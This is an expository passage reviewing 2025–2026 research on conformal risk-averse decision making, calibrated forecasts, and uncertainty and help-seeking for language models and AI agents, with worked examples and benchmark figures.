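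*Conformal Risk-Averse Decision Making with Action Conditional Guarantee* (Zhu, Kiyani and colleagues, 2026) provides such a guarantee. The certificate holds with probability at least 1 − α among the patients who receive a given action. The method, AC-RAC, replaces the single β with a separate parameter for each action and sets these parameters using the pinball loss. Adjusting a parameter also changes which patients receive the action, so the groups shift during calibration. The guarantee is still exact under exchangeability for a finite list of actions.

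The best prediction sets still give a valid policy, but they are no longer always enough, because a policy that doesn't come from sets may have higher certificates. Zhu and colleagues give the example of a specialized treatment that is excellent for a few easy patients and bad for others. A policy that isn't based on sets can reserve the treatment for the easy patients, while the set-based policy may fall back on a safe default for those near the boundary.

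On the X-rays at α = 0.05, AC-RAC was the only method that met the target for every action. It also made fewer critical errors than RAC, with slightly lower certificates. RAC never chose quarantine, and AC-RAC chose it for 2.72% of patients. RAC's sets contained 3.25 of the four conditions on average, so at least three quarters of the sets contained two or more. If the utilities were those in the table above, RAC sent every patient with such a set for more tests. Much of RAC's safety on this task would then come from a fallback that is tolerable under every condition, and many real decisions have no such fallback.

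RAC and AC-RAC also assume that the action doesn't affect what is being predicted. That is reasonable for a diagnosis, but not for whether a patient recovers, which can depend on the treatment. *Prediction Sets for Counterfactual Decisions* (2026) extends the approach to such outcomes. Its method calibrates on past patients who received the action that the new policy would choose, and gives more weight to those who were unlikely to receive it.

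### Unknown utilities and human users

Another difficulty is that someone has to supply the utilities. Kiyani and colleagues suggest estimating them or working from preferences between actions, and they name robustness to wrong utilities as a topic for future research. Zhu and colleagues also take the utilities as given, as do Wang and Dobriban.

Small errors in the stated utilities do limited damage. If each is within 1 point of the true utility, a certificate of 7 still guarantees at least 6 with the same probability. Choosing an action from a given set requires even less accuracy, because the max-min rule depends only on how the outcomes rank from worst to best, so its insensitivity to a tenfold loss is an advantage here. RAC as a whole does depend on the sizes of the utilities, because it trades one patient's certificate against another's.

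Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, raise broader doubts about giving prediction sets to people. A set doesn't show which of its members are more likely, so someone who maximizes expected utility has no single best way to use it. They accept that the max-min rule gives cautious users a best way to use a set, and that caution may be reasonable in medicine. But people in earlier studies used sets in other ways, for instance to check a judgment they had already made. The measured benefits are also small. In one study, sets helped most on images unlike the training data, and even there they improved accuracy by only 4 percentage points over a list of the model's top guesses with their scores.

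Hullman and colleagues also question whether coverage should take priority, and suggest maximizing it subject to a minimum utility instead. This objection is weaker against RAC than against ordinary conformal prediction, because coverage in RAC only serves to make the utility certificate hold. Their point about private information is harder to answer. A doctor who has examined the patient may know things that the model doesn't, and a guarantee based only on the model's inputs can then fail to hold given what the doctor knows. Calibrated forecasts have the same weakness. Hassani's group later studied human experts who propose their own sets.

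### Acting on partly calibrated forecasts

RAC designs its sets for one utility function. A hospital might prefer a single forecast that many departments can use, but full calibration is hard to achieve, since the data it requires grow exponentially with the number of possible outcomes. Kiyani, Hassani and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts*, ask how to act when a forecast f passes only some tests of calibration. Each test is a function h of the forecast, and passing it means that

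E[h(f(X))(Y − f(X))] = 0.

If h equals 1 for forecasts in some range and 0 otherwise, the condition requires the average forecast in that range to match the average outcome for those forecasts.

Many relations between forecasts and outcomes may be consistent with the tests, and the robust policy maximizes expected utility under the worst of them. Kiyani and colleagues show that this policy is a best response to a pessimistic correction of the forecast, which is efficient to compute for any finite list of tests. In the simplest case, we know only that forecasts are right on average over all patients. The robust policy then ignores individual forecasts and treats everyone according to the average forecast. If forecasts are right on average within each of several ranges, the policy treats each patient according to the average forecast in that patient's range.

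With m possible actions, m suitable tests are enough to make plain best response optimal again, one for each action. Each test covers the forecasts for which its action is the best response. Suppose taking no action is the best response for two equally large groups of patients, with COVID-19 forecasts of 10% and 20%. The test requires 15% of these patients to have COVID-19. It would still pass if the true rates were reversed, at 20% and 10%, but the average utility of taking no action is 8.5 in either case.

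The same holds for every action, so the average payoff from best response always equals the payoff the forecasts predict. No other policy can guarantee more, because the forecasts might be entirely correct, in which case best response is optimal. Adding further tests doesn't change this. One forecast can therefore serve several departments if it passes the tests for all their decisions.

Developers who can't impose these tests may have a model that already passes a weaker one. A model with a linear last layer, fully trained to minimize squared error, passes the test h(v) = v. Kiyani and colleagues used this fact in experiments on bike rentals and California house prices, where the policy chose one of three levels of staffing or investment. On ordinary test data, the robust policy had slightly lower average utility than best response, 0.463 against 0.474 for bikes and 0.207 against 0.216 for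 housing. When each policy was evaluated under its own worst case, the robust policy did better, with 0.410 against 0.393 for bikes and 0.164 against 0.155 for housing. The researchers constructed these worst cases to satisfy the calibration test, so the results confirm the theory but don't show how often such shifts occur in practice.

The robust policy protects against errors in the forecast, but not against the chance of a bad outcome when the forecast is correct. Kiyani and colleagues assume here that decision makers are risk neutral, so they maximize expected utility rather than seek a guaranteed level of utility. For the patient with a 30% chance of COVID-19, if the forecast passes all the tests for the X-ray decision, the robust policy is again to take no action.

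## Language models, human experts and AI agents, 2025 to 2026

RAC and the methods before it need a list of possible answers. The X-ray task had four conditions, and the Llama 2 test of CPL used multiple-choice questions. A language model answering an open question can produce any text, and its user often sees only samples, one per query. If ten samples don't include the right answer, no threshold on a conformity score can put it into the prediction set.

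### Answers that have not appeared yet

*Conformal Prediction Beyond the Seen* (Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues, 2025) adds a fallback label, "everything else", for all answers the model hasn't produced. A set with this label always covers the truth but gives the user very little information, so the paper's method, CPQ, is designed to use the label as rarely as possible for a given coverage target and average number of queries.

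Whether the label is needed depends on the missing mass, the probability that the right answer is not among the samples so far. CPQ estimates it with the Good–Turing estimator, a classical formula that takes the share of samples whose answer appeared exactly once. The reasoning is that if we set one sample aside, its answer is absent from the rest only if that answer appeared once. Suppose a model answers an arithmetic problem ten times and gives 42 five times, 40 twice, 44 twice and 38 once. One of the ten samples has a unique answer, so the estimated missing mass is 10%.

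CPQ also estimates that one more sample would reduce the missing mass by 2N₂/t², where t is the number of samples and N₂ is the number of answers that appeared exactly twice. In the example this is 2 × 2/100, or 4 percentage points. Noorani and colleagues prove that the best way to allocate a limited number of queries is to keep sampling on each prompt until this gain falls below a threshold shared by all prompts. They set the threshold on part of the calibration data so that the average number of queries stays within the limit. If all ten answers had been different, the estimated missing mass would be 100% but the estimated gain would be zero, so the rule would stop sampling on that prompt.

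The conformity score of a sampled answer is one minus its estimated probability, and the score of the fallback, "everything else", is two minus the estimated missing mass. The fallback therefore never scores below a sampled answer and enters a set last. The remaining steps follow split conformal prediction. If the threshold is 1.7, every set contains all the sampled answers, and prompts with an estimated missing mass of at least 30% also get the fallback. Coverage reaches the target for any model if the data are exchangeable.

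The main test used GSM8K, a collection of school-level arithmetic problems, with the model Mixtral-8x7B and a 95% target. The researchers compared CPQ with two earlier methods, CLM and SCOPE-Gen, after adding the fallback label to both and matching the average number of queries. The fallback appeared in 16% of CPQ's sets, 70% of CLM's and 61% of SCOPE-Gen's. CPQ's figure varied a lot across random splits of the 300 problems, with a standard deviation of 14 points.

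The 95% figure counts every set with the "everything else" fallback as correct. Without those sets, about 94% of the remaining, more useful sets contained the right answer (79 of every 84). The method works less well when a model repeats the same wrong answer ten times. The estimated missing mass is then zero, and the right answer gets the highest possible score, 2. If this happens on more than a fraction α of the calibration prompts, the threshold rises to 2 and every set includes "everything else".

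### When a person proposes the set

Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification*, make use of knowledge that the model lacks by letting a human expert propose a set of answers, which the AI then revises. They look for the smallest final sets that meet two requirements:

- **Low counterfactual harm:** if the expert's set contains the right answer, the final set loses it with probability at most ε.
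- **Complementarity:** if the expert's set lacks the right answer, the final set adds it with probability at least 1 − δ.

The optimal set contains every answer whose probability is high enough, with one cutoff for answers the expert proposed and another for all others. The AI might keep a doctor's diagnosis that has a probability of 5%, but add a new diagnosis only if its probability is above 30%. To find the cutoffs, the algorithm splits the calibration cases by whether the expert's set contained the correct answer and computes the usual conformal threshold within each group.

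One test used ImageNet-16H, a set of distorted photographs in 16 categories that many people had labelled. The human sets were the two labels that people chose most often for each photograph. At the strongest distortion, these sets contained the correct label 80% of the time. The revised sets contained it 90% of the time with an average of 1.49 labels, while an image classifier alone needed 1.65 labels for about the same coverage. The settings were ε = 0.05 and, according to the paper, δ = 0.70. However, 0.70 must be the value of 1 − δ, because 0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.70 = 0.90, whereas δ = 0.70 would give a coverage of only about 82%.

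These human sets pooled the answers of several people, and nobody saw the revised sets. Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Round Human–AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements*, therefore ran a study with 50 online participants. Each participant saw an image for one second, gave a range of three numbers for how many shapes of a certain kind it contained, and revised the range after seeing the AI's set. With one version of the algorithm, participants whose range had contained the right number dropped that number in 5.1% of trials if the AI's sets had kept it, and in 35.3% if they hadn't. Some of this difference may be due to harder images, on which both people and the AI make more mistakes. But the researchers also assigned participants at random to different versions, and those whose AI could drop the right number in up to 30% of trials dropped it more often themselves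 than those whose AI had a 5% limit.

People change their proposals as they get used to the AI, which breaks exchangeability. Both papers therefore offer an online algorithm that adjusts its thresholds whenever the correct answer becomes known. In the single-round version with ε = 5%, the threshold rises by 0.95η, where η is a step size, when a correct answer that the expert had is lost, and falls by 0.05η when one is kept. These changes cancel out at one error for every 19 successes. The threshold can't drift far beyond the range of the scores, so over a long run the error rate must approach 5%, however the person or the model behaves. The group's work on agents uses the same reasoning.

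### What agents still lack

An AI agent, such as one that books flights or edits a database, takes many steps and may do something irreversible before anyone checks its work. Oh, Park and colleagues (2026), including Hassani, argue in *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* that existing measures of uncertainty are poorly suited to such systems. The paper appeared at that year's meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics.

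They tried to predict which runs would fail on τ²-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service. They judged each uncertainty measure by the chance that it gives a failed run a higher score than a successful one, which is 0.5 for guessing. GPT-4.1's stated confidence scored 0.58 on retail tasks and 0.69 on telecom tasks. For Kimi-K2.5 on retail tasks, a measure based on the probabilities of the words the model wrote scored 0.47, slightly worse than guessing.

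Oh and colleagues define the uncertainty of a run as the sum of the uncertainties of the initial request, each action by the agent and each reply from a user or tool. Most existing measures cover only the actions and don't account for what the agent learns during the run. The agent can resolve an ambiguity by asking the customer a question, so a run that starts out uncertain may end safely. On the telecom tasks, average uncertainty even fell more sharply towards the end of failed runs than of successful ones.

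### When to ask for help

In *Strategic Decision Support for AI Agents*, Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026) ask whether help would improve an agent's output, rather than how uncertain the agent is. An agent may be unsure about a problem for which the available help is useless. It may also confidently declare a patient healthy when more tests by a clinician would reveal Alzheimer's disease.

In their framework, the agent drafts an output, then either keeps it or asks a person, a tool or another model for support. The value of support is the probability, given the task and the draft, that support would materially improve the output. Among cases where support would have improved the output, the missed-support error is the share in which the agent acted alone. If support would improve 200 of 1,000 tasks, a 10% target allows about 20 misses, or 2% of all tasks.

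The aim is to ask as rarely as possible while meeting the target. Kiyani and colleagues prove that the best policy is to ask whenever the value of support exceeds a threshold, with a random choice for tasks exactly at the threshold if necessary. Every request costs the same in their model, so the agent should start with the tasks on which a request is most likely to pay off. Suppose the 1,000 tasks fall into three groups:

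| Number of tasks | Value of support | Tasks that help would improve | Requests under the best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 80% | 160 | 200 |
| 300 | 10% | 30 | 200 |
| 500 | 2% | 10 | 0 |

To miss only 20 of the 200 improvable tasks, the agent has to catch 180. It catches 160 by making a request on every task in the top group and another 20 by doing the same on two thirds of the middle group, which takes 400 requests. An agent that picked tasks at random would need 900.

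### Why some requests must be random

The value of support is unknown in practice, so the online algorithm, called SOS, works with a score that estimates it:

1. Compute the score, a number between 0 and 1, for the new task.
2. If the score is at or above the current threshold, ask for help. If it is below, ask anyway with a small probability μ.
3. After a request, compare the outputs with and without help. If help didn't improve the output, leave the threshold unchanged.
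4. If help did improve the output, raise the threshold by ηα for a task that scored above it, or lower it by η(1 − μ − α)/μ for a task that scored below it. Here α is the target for the missed-support error.

The random requests are necessary because the agent learns whether help would have mattered only when it asks. Without them, a threshold that had drifted too high would stop nearly all requests, and the agent would never find out that it was missing useful help.

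With μ and α both at 10%, a successful random request lowers the threshold by 8η, while a successful ordinary request raises it by 0.1η. The downward step is so large partly because each improvable task found at random represents about ten below the threshold. In the example with 200 improvable tasks, the upward and downward steps balance when about 178 of the tasks score above the threshold and 22 below. Random requests find about two of those 22, which leaves the 20 misses that the target allows.

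The guarantee requires no assumptions about the tasks, the agent or the quality of the score. A poor score leads to more requests but doesn't raise the long-run error. For any finite run, the missed-support error exceeds the target by at most a margin that shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√(μN), where N is the number of improvable tasks. The constants are so large that with μ = 0.1, η = 0.05 and 95% confidence, the bound is above 100% for 200 improvable tasks and guarantees nothing. Reducing the margin to 5 percentage points takes more than 140,000 improvable tasks.

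*When to Trust the Cheap Check* (Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) also uses random requests, in a method that decides whether to accept an answer, reject it or run a reliable but more resource-intensive check. On small Sudoku puzzles, a system that ran this check on every step solved 44.2% with 5.32 checks per puzzle. The selective method solved 43.1% with 2.87 checks per puzzle.

### Tests against agents that decide for themselves

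Kiyani and colleagues tested SOS on four tasks. On DDXPlus, the agent diagnoses synthetic patients and can request further history, examination findings and laboratory results. On WikiSQL, it answers questions about tables and can run database queries. On VirtualHome, it plans household chores and can ask the resident where things are. On MATH, it solves competition problems and can get hints from a stronger model.

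In the baseline, the agent drafted an answer and then decided for itself whether to ask. Each cell below gives the share of tasks on which the agent asked, followed by its missed-support error.

| Task | Qwen-2.5-7B | Gemini-2.5-Flash | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDXPlus | 23% / 71% | 47% / 53% | 54% / 28% |
| WikiSQL | 76% / 11% | 46% / 43% | 30% / 63% |
| VirtualHome | 42% / 58% | 63% / 34% | 49% / 46% |
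| MATH | 28% / 71% | 65% / 14% | 53% / 37% |

An agent that asked for help on a random 47% of tasks would miss 53% of the tasks where help would improve its answer, so an asking rate and a miss rate that add up to 100% indicate pure chance. The two rates add up to within a point of 100% for Gemini on DDXPlus and for Qwen on VirtualHome and MATH. Several other pairs are only slightly better than chance. Gemini asked for help on 65% of the MATH problems, although help would have improved only 4% of its answers.

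The researchers then ran SOS with each baseline's missed-support error as the target, and SOS's error settled near it for all 12 combinations of task and model. When SOS learned its score from a numerical representation of the task text, it requested help less often than the baseline in all 12. When the score started from the model's stated confidence and SOS learned a correction, it requested help less often in 11. Stated confidence without a correction was unreliable and sometimes led to more requests than the baseline, as with Qwen on WikiSQL.

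These results show that a simple learned score can predict when agents need help better than the agents did. But where the agent's own choices were no better than chance, any useful signal would have beaten them. Only two of the 12 targets were below 15%, so the tests provide little evidence about how much help an agent would need under a strict limit. The three models are also well behind the best ones of late 2026, which may be better at predicting when they need help.

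### Limits of the missed-support guarantee

SOS controls the error over a run of tasks, not for each action. If 20 of the 200 improvable tasks were irreversible payments, the agent could act alone on all 20 and still meet a 10% target by asking for help on the other 180.

The error also counts every miss equally, whether the result is a clumsy sentence or a deleted database. Kiyani and colleagues leave a graded measure of improvement to future work. A developer could already count only cases where help prevents serious damage, and the guarantee would then apply to them. But such cases are rarer, so the bound would take much longer to become informative.

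The method depends on a sound test of whether help improved the output. In the experiments on diagnosis, tables and mathematics, the researchers compared answers with an answer key, which a deployed agent won't have. They suggest that if the help is reliable, any change in the output can count as an improvement. But on DDXPlus, help corrected 10.6% of Qwen's diagnoses while overall accuracy fell from 37.4% to 36.9%, so help must have changed about 11% of the diagnoses from right to wrong. Counting any change as an improvement would include these new errors. The missed-support error doesn't penalize them either, because it considers only the cases in which help would have been useful.

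For open-ended outputs, researchers have to choose what counts as an improvement, and their choice affects the measured error. For the same agent behaviour on VirtualHome, Gemini's missed-support error was 34% if any closer match to a reference plan counted as an improvement, and 51% if the plan made with help had to reach a fixed standard.

SOS makes one decision about a whole output, whereas an agent on a long task might need help at any step. Oh and colleagues explain that uncertainty at a single step is hard to interpret because it can mean either that the agent doesn't know what to do or that several actions would work equally well. Their framework also doesn't cover tools and users that give the agent false information. Researchers who want guarantees for individual steps will have few benchmarks to test them on, since only four of the 44 agent benchmarks that Oh and colleagues surveyed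 evaluate every turn.
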